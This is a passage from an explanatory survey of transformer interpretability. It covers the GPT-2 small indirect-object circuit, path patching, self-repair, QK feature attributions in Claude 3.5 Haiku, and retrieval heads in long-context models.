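| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also write where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
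| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the answer mainly after someone removes the name movers |

The circuit uses all three forms of composition. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys. Duplicate-token and induction heads change the values that the S-inhibition heads copy. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

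The induction heads would normally raise the score for "went", the token that followed the first "John". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

To test whether name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream vector at a name by a head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding. For name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

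The S-inhibition heads write two signals at "to": which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. Reversing only the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results fairly well:

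$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because output from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching doesn't show where a head's output goes. If replacing the output of head 8.6 lowers the score for "Mary", the head may have written to the logits directly, changed a name mover's query, or acted through another head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate the connection between a sending head and one receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final stream vector.

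The method needs an original sentence and a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

1. Run the model on both sentences and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its recorded output for that sentence. The only exception is the sending head, which gets its output from the second sentence. Recompute the MLP layers and the normalization as usual.
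3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run. No other head could pass the change on, so any difference came straight from the sending head or through MLP layers.
4. Run the original sentence a final time. Replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Path patching identified the name movers and negative name movers when the receiver was the final stream vector, and the four S-inhibition heads when the receiver was the name movers' queries. Patching the connections from all four S-inhibition heads to those queries at once made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". Two more rounds of path patching led to the earlier heads.

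### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar of the template but not the identity of the names. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the full model, their three criteria are:

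- **Faithfulness.** $F(C)$ should be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness.** After removing the same set of heads $K$ from both, $F(C\setminus K)$ should still be close to $F(M\setminus K)$, whatever $K$ is. This held for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for counterexamples found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit should matter, at least once some other heads are missing. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

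Every head in the circuit therefore contributes, but the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. The sets that revealed this each contained heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain these sets.

Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit. A circuit with only 13 heads, none of them backup or negative heads, had a gap of 0.1 from the full model, smaller than the full circuit's gap. But it did much worse than the full circuit on completeness, when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them.

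The analysis also left the MLP layers in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between positions, but not much about how the model transforms it within a position.

If GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors, and this prediction did hold. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of "John" instead.

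### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads contributed more, and the negative heads reduced the difference less, an effect researchers call self-repair. One negative head, 10.7, even began to increase the difference.

Self-repair makes single ablations misleading. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a later head normally adds 0.2 but adds 1.9 when the name mover is removed. Removing the name mover lowers the total from 2.2 to 1.9, so it would appear to contribute 0.3 instead of 2.0. Direct logit attribution would give the correct figure here, since the 2.0 is a direct effect.

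The effect also occurs in other tasks and models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall makes another layer contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, it used the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing a head still changed the output noticeably.

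Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to tolerate missing parts because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Later work found a cause that doesn't depend on dropout. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), head 10.7 has one main role on all kinds of text: if earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the context, the head lowers that token's score. This reduces the model's overconfidence in copying. When the name movers are removed, nothing strongly predicts "Mary", so 10.7 suppresses it less. This mechanism accounts for 39% of self-repair in a narrow task.

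Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to other components. They take two prompts with opposite answers and vary one component's activation between them. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is its normal activation, $\lambda = -1$ is its activation on the other prompt, and $\lambda = 0$ is the midpoint. The support that a later component $r$ gives to the correct answer then follows a straight line:

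$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the later component contributes −1.0 in the intact model, so it works against the correct answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 0.5. An ablation would therefore make the component appear to switch on to help, although the same rule applies in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights.

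They tested the rule on true-or-false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where 68 of 81 downstream directions had a reliable slope. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task fit the rule, all of them counterweights, and the other three did not. For those seven, this is good evidence against a backup mechanism that activates only after a failure. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

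Setting a component's output to zero or to its average changes it by a different amount on each prompt, so two ordinary ablations of the same head can give different results.

### What passes between heads

Path patching shows that head 8.6 affects head 9.9, but not which part of its output matters. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for the answer in the QK circuit. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term has a direction $u_k$ on the query side, a direction $v_k$ on the key side, and a strength $\sigma_k$. For a head in GPT-2 small, the attention score (before scaling) becomes

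$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_j)$$

A term is large only if the destination vector has a component along $u_k$ and the source vector has one along $v_k$, so each pair of directions can act as a channel between heads. These directions come directly from the model's weights, unlike the dictionary features that researchers use to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

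Franco and Crovella separate signal from noise by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they discard the last four, which add up to −1. The remaining two add up to 19, close to the full score of 18.

In GPT-2 small, usually no more than 20 of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. The number depended on what each head does. The previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term, since it only has to recognise adjacent positions. The S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens.

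This filter also helps identify which heads sent the signal. Many earlier heads write something that head 9.9 can read at "to", but when Franco and Crovella considered only the few relevant directions, head 8.6 stood out, followed by two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9. Their method needs one run of the model and no second sentence, so it gives evidence for this part of the circuit without relying on patching.

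They then removed individual signals from the stream. This barely changed the vectors, which usually had a cosine similarity above 0.999 before and after, but removing almost any of the tested signals hurt performance, and doubling it helped. Their trace only partly matched the 2022 circuit. Its most frequent connections included 69% of the original heads, and about half of the heads in the trace were not in the original circuit. The trace covered only cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token.

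It isn't obvious why singular vectors should correspond to anything meaningful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* by adding an attention head to the toy model of superposition. They trained the head to attend whenever feature $x$ was present at the destination and feature $y$ at the source. The trained QK circuit had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along $x$ and $y$.

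They also proved a version of this result for a single pair of features, in which the query-side vector is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}x$. Here $\Sigma = XX^{\top}$, and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur at the destination. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the vector points in the same direction as $x$. With features as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy model was still above 0.75.

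The evidence from real models is indirect because their true features are unknown. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors could typically account for a head's preference for a token in the name task. This sparsity emerged during training, and randomly rotating the singular vectors removed it. The match between singular vectors and features is less clear when a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, because some features must share a direction.

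### Circuits for individual prompts

The 2022 circuit is an average over many sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head that attends strongly to a token, the method splits the output of every earlier component into parts along the head's singular vectors. It ranks these parts by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed parts are the signals that caused the head to attend, and the method then repeats this for the heads that produced them. Circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method.

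The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, "Kelly", comes second. Four heads mark it with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. Since attention weights sum to one, this also reduces its attention to "Jack". When the correct name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and head 9.9 receives more general signals about sentence structure.

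This changes the original account slightly. The same name mover does the final copying in both cases, but different information guides it. In some sentences, an S-inhibition head seems to steer the name mover towards the right name as well as away from the wrong one.

The labels deserve some caution because language models both wrote and judged them. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge could match its label to relevant text better than chance, which was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

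A bigger problem is that two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the task of copying a token from an earlier sequence. They divided tokens into four bands by frequency and added a mixed control group. They then used an automated method to extract three circuits per group from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

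Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly from the same frequency band. Connections specific to one band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the negative result is some evidence that the model doesn't treat rare and common tokens differently.

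In GPT-2 small, both the connections and the content of the signals differ between the two name orders, which is stronger evidence for two routes than a difference in connections alone. Running the circuit for one name order on sentences with the other would test this directly.

Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. The 87% faithfulness score from 2022 was measured by keeping whole heads, so it tests the list of heads but not the individual connections between them.

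### Errors in fast approximations

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which becomes expensive in large models. Many researchers use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. If $M(a)$ is the output score and patching changes an activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the true effect and its estimate are

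$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line. If $M(a)=a^2$, $a=1$ and $\delta=1$, the true effect is 3, but the gradient is 2, so the estimate is 2. Most of the error usually comes from curvature, and adding the term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives, corrects it. In the example this term is 1, which brings the estimate to exactly 3.

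Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components in GPT-2 small's name task, the average error was 18.07% of the range of true effects. The correction reduced it to 12.00% when they applied the patch in one step, and to 2.97% when they divided it into five. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18.03%.

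Such errors can leave a head out of a circuit. Head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. (Zhang and Wang describe 4.11 as a duplicate-token head, although Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous-token head.) Attribution patching still found 95% of the 20 most important heads, so it works well as a first screening on this task. These errors don't affect the original circuit because Wang and colleagues ran the full interventions.

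### What patching one head at a time can miss

Even an exact patching result may not hold after another part of the model changes. If patching a name mover raises the logit difference by 0.5, the name mover won't necessarily still add 0.5 after a change to an S-inhibition head. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) uses two heads to show why.

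Let head A feed head B, and describe each output by one number, $a$ and $b$. Both are normally 0, and B always copies A, so $b=a$ unless someone intervenes. Now compare two possible rules for the model's output:

$$y_1 = a+b \qquad\qquad y_2 = a+b+a(b-a)$$

If you patch A, $b$ changes to match $a$, so $b-a$ is zero. If you patch B, $a$ is zero. The extra term is zero in both cases, so experiments on one head at a time can't distinguish the rules. Setting $a=1$ and $b=3$ together can, because the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 6.

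Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four measurements. If $Y(u,v)$ is the output with A set to $u$ and B set to $v$, and 0 stands for a head's normal output, then

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero when B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the example, the first rule gives $4-1-3+0=0$ and the second gives $6-0-3+0=3$.

They applied the test to the S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, but the largest single deviation was 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small $T$ in all eight templates. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to numerical noise.

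This is reassuring, but the test is narrow. It holds the name mover's output fixed, so it shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost by simple addition. It deliberately blocks the main way S-inhibition heads work, which is by changing what the name movers attend to.

### What survives of the original account

The sequence of steps has held up better than the list of 26 heads. Tracing methods that don't use patching find the same route from the repeated name through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, which still do the final copying. The backup and negative heads also exist, but they look more like side effects of general behaviour than mechanisms specific to this task.

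The exact set of heads seems to depend partly on chance during training. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small. For each subset, they replaced the heads' output at the last token with their output from a sentence that repeated the other name, and checked whether the model switched its answer. Replacing the output of three of the four S-inhibition heads was enough to make it switch. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed different sets. The researchers also warn against small samples, because with 100 prompts, simple estimates accepted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time.

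There is some evidence that larger models use the same overall route. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines six models, including GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1, and identifies one subspace at the second mention of the repeated name and another at the last token. Flipping the information in these subspaces reversed the answer in every model. The study scores how reliably a model ranks the right name above the wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In five of the models, removing the subspace at the repeated name left the score at 0.76–0.88, and removing the one at the last token left it at 0.72–0.97. Removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. In GPT-2 small, removing 13 dimensions at the repeated name was enough to lower the score to about chance, while Gemma-2 required 448. These results concern positions in the sentence, so they don't establish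 that larger models have the same classes of heads.

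## Why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do

In large models, researchers often trace features instead of whole heads, because a single head can do several unrelated things. Anthropic's main tool for this, the attribution graph, could at first show what information attention moved in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but not why a head read from one position and not another. This was a large gap, and in July 2025 Anthropic researchers filled part of it by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

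### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at one prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one in *Circuit Tracing* by first training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the features active on the prompt, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another.

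These contributions add up properly only if each feature's effect on the next is linear, so the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their thought experiment. The graph then includes the effects of the OV circuits but not those of the QK circuits.

For some prompts, the QK circuits are the part that needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" features at the earlier name to the output "Sally", so it shows that the model copied the name, but not that "Aunt" came before it or that this mattered. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases, and concede that this case could count as a step back from the 2021 analysis of two-layer models.

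### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score is bilinear before softmax. If you hold the key vector fixed, the score is a linear function of the stream at the query position, and vice versa. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at both positions as a sum of features:

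$$x_q = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i + \text{bias} + \text{error}_q \qquad\qquad x_k = \sum_j \beta_j f_j + \text{bias} + \text{error}_k$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of a feature, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the strengths of features at the two positions. Substituting both sums into the score, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, gives

$$x_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_k = \sum_i\sum_j \alpha_i\,\beta_j\left(f_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K f_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

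The terms in this sum are QK attributions. Each one depends on how active the two features are and on how strongly the head's weights connect them.

Suppose the query position contains $2a+b$ and the key position contains $3c+d$, where the letters stand for feature directions. The head's weights give the pair $a$ and $c$ an interaction of 0.5, the pair $b$ and $d$ an interaction of 1, and the other two pairs 0. The score is then

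$$2\times3\times0.5 + 1\times1\times1 = 4$$

The first pair accounts for three quarters of the score, even though the weights connect the second pair more strongly. Removing either $a$ from the query or $c$ from the key would lower the score to 1.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* had pointed out earlier that listing the features on the query and key sides separately gives the concepts involved but not which keys matter to which queries. Kamath and colleagues use pairs of features instead. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, so they sort the pairs by size and look at the largest.

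### Finding the heads behind an edge

Before expanding any scores, the researchers need to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. They calculate a head loading for each one. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top}W_O^hW_V^h\,v_s\right)A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the attention weight. If the strengths are 2 and 1.5, the OV term is 0.4 and the attention weight is 0.9, the loading is 1.08. A second head with the same OV term but an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of only 0.06, so its attention pattern hardly matters for this edge.

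The formula applies when information passes through one head at a time. But between two features ten layers apart, information could pass through a head in any of those layers, or through a chain of several, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then include contributions from several heads in one layer, but not from chains of heads. However, this method loses the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders allowed, so an edge may describe only the specific prompt.

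One alternative was to imitate an attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*. The transcoder detects features at the source position, moves each of them using a fixed weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes the result at the destination. Because it reuses those patterns, it can't be used to explain where they come from. Its errors also build up from layer to layer, which is why Kamath and colleagues chose features in the residual stream instead.

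Multi-token transcoders provided some evidence that a single feature can be spread across several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature to use only one head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. But as of May 2026, Anthropic's researchers had no confirmed example of such a feature in a real language model, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026).

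### "Aunt Sally"

The new method shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the "Aunt Sally" prompt in the same two steps that a two-layer model uses for induction, although the features are more abstract than matching tokens.

At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt". Most of the attention score comes from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." These heads add information to the "Sally" position that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" and copy it. Their scores are higher for names in general, and more specifically for names of aunts and uncles.

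Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by reducing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it, but the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. This is good evidence that the features control where the heads attend, rather than just being active there.

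The researchers suspect that one copied name requires changes to so many heads because later heads compensate for the changes (self-repair). When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many.

An attention score can have several independent causes. For example, the model completes "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query interact with "name of aunt/uncle" features in the key. Pairs that mix these two interactions contribute little to the score, so a single pair of directions could not produce this pattern.

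Luger and colleagues found an even looser form of induction in a head active on poetry. At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for the vowel sound interacts with a key feature for a line break after a similar sound. It then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

### A French antonym

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand*. The original attribution graph for this prompt had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers guessed that some heads reverse the meaning of what they copy. There was already some evidence for such heads in other models, where *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* had identified heads whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

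Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges, and the QK attributions helped explain why those heads were active on this prompt. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features in the queries, *grand* became much less likely, and the model began to predict *petit* or words with a similar meaning, such as *faible*. Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. So the heads seem to depend on a request for an opposite at the current position and, to a lesser extent, on a suitable word to reverse.

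### Correct answers and plausible statements

In another prompt, the model has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The old graph showed that it copied "B", but not how it chose "B" over the other letters.

In the new analysis, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features in the keys around the second option. These features interact partly with a constant term in the query, so the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. To test the explanation, the researchers reduced the "correct answer" features for option B, and in further runs also added them to option A or C. The model's answer changed in line with the proposed mechanism.

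But this doesn't explain how the model first marks 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features appear to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War II" in the question. Error nodes hide how this information moves between tokens, so it is still unclear how the model retrieves the historical fact.

In another case, the answer depends on which heads carry the information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt has "red" instead. In both graphs, the important edges start from fairly generic features at "banana" that don't explain the different answers, but the head loadings do. One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carries the edge for yellow, and a set of discordance heads carries it for red. Banana and yellow together raise the attention scores of the concordance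 heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while banana and red do the reverse.

Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given.

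### Limits of QK attributions

QK attributions explain a position's score, but not how that score competes with others in the softmax. If a head can see ten positions, a score of 4 gives one of them a weight of 0.86 when all the others score 0, but only 0.47 when one other position also scores 4. The list of feature pairs for that position is the same in both cases. Researchers can break down the scores of competing positions too, but they have to choose and inspect those positions by hand, so a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" would be easy to miss.

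The analysis also ignores word order. If a text mentions several aunts, a head at a name should presumably attend to the nearest title, but Kamath and colleagues leave open how it does so. With rotary position encoding, part of the answer lies outside the residual stream. Reconstruction errors are another problem, appearing as unexplained terms in the scores and as error nodes in the graph.

Naming a head after its role in one prompt can also mislead. Luger and colleagues examined the multiple-choice head on a broad range of text, and none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant, and then copy it. Features for different kinds of relevant content are almost at right angles in the residual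 stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that these are all one general behaviour, though they had looked at only a handful of examples.

Other heads do have unrelated functions. One head in the line-breaking circuit also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, as well as the pieces of a long word. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, but the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this limit.

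Looking at tokens alone can also mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written Zambian features at the "a", and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They also tested 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city.

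Starting from the weights can reduce the dependence on particular prompts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) took features from Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models and calculated how every pair would interact in each head of the next layer. They flagged query features that would put more than 95% of their simulated attention on only ten key features, and key features that would attract a lot of attention from several queries. They then removed the flagged features on real text. Across their tests, removing flagged query features had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparable feature. For flagged key features, the median effect was 9 to 37 times as large. This shows that researchers can use the weights to find features that steer attention, although the method covers only direct effects on the next layer.

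### Contrastive covariances

All these analyses depend on the quality of a feature dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without one by comparing keys that match a query in some chosen respect with keys that don't. They multiply every number in a query by every number in a key, average the resulting matrices over many examples of each kind, and subtract:

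$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two numbers each. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the category, and the second varies independently around zero. For matching pairs, the product of the first numbers is always 1, and for the others it is always −1, so the difference is 2. The other products cancel out, which leaves

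$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 1, so the head compares categories along a single direction. In real heads, the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the relevant directions for queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained to match two known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. Otherwise the head stored them in superposition and the estimates became unreliable.

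They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Some of the model's heads attend to list items in a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories they tested needed only one dimension. Other heads find the right box after a list of statements like "the jam is in box Z". Matching by the object's place in the list usually took two or three dimensions, and matching by the object itself took nine or ten.

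Swapping these components between the keys of two tokens shifted attention from one to the other. For the boxes, swapping both kinds of information moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. For the categories, some attention stayed on the original token, so the heads must use other information too.

The method also divides each score into a part for list order, a part for object identity, and an unexplained remainder. If the first two overlap, the method assigns the shared part to whichever one the researchers subtract first. Unlike a feature dictionary, it can find only what someone has thought to look for. It is therefore suited to testing a precise hypothesis about a head, whereas QK attributions are more useful when nobody knows yet what the head responds to.

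### Training models to use less attention

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model instead of the method of analysis. It adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. Each gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and its chance of being open depends on the query and key. A closed gate passes no information, however large the softmax weight. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit.

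| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of the target. For GPT-2, which the researchers trained on 64-token sequences, this leaves each head with fewer than ten connections per sequence.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. On a task that required copying a sequence of letters, nine heads explained 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

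Draye and colleagues also examined the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original model. The results only partly agree with the antonym case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the researchers regard them as agreeing. In the sparse GPT-2, "opposite" features mainly affected the keys, and the queries depended on features for bracketed tokens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the strongest intervention was on "opposite" features in the queries.

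The two models are very different, so there is no reason to expect identical mechanisms. It is less clear how closely the sparse GPT-2 resembles the original GPT-2. Their similar losses show that they predict text about equally well, but the extra training could have replaced the original mechanism with a simpler one.

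## How models fetch facts from earlier in a long text

To answer a question about one sentence in a document of 50,000 tokens, a language model has to attend to that sentence and carry its content to the position where it generates the answer. Researchers have studied this process by scoring attention heads on where they attend and then removing the highest-scoring ones, or by swapping parts of the residual stream between two runs to learn what information directs a head to the right sentence.

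### Retrieval heads and the copy score

The usual test is called needle in a haystack. A researcher inserts a short sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to look for heads that copy. They count a token as copied by a head if the head puts its largest attention weight on that token in the needle at the moment the model generates the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, then

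$$\text{copy score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat sandwiches in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly:

| Generated token | Where the head attends most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| sandwiches | "sandwiches" in the needle | yes |
| in | "in" elsewhere in the haystack | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
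| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | no |

The head's score is 3/5, or 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged such scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. The head in the example would qualify even if it scored 0.6 in a quarter of the tests and zero in the rest.

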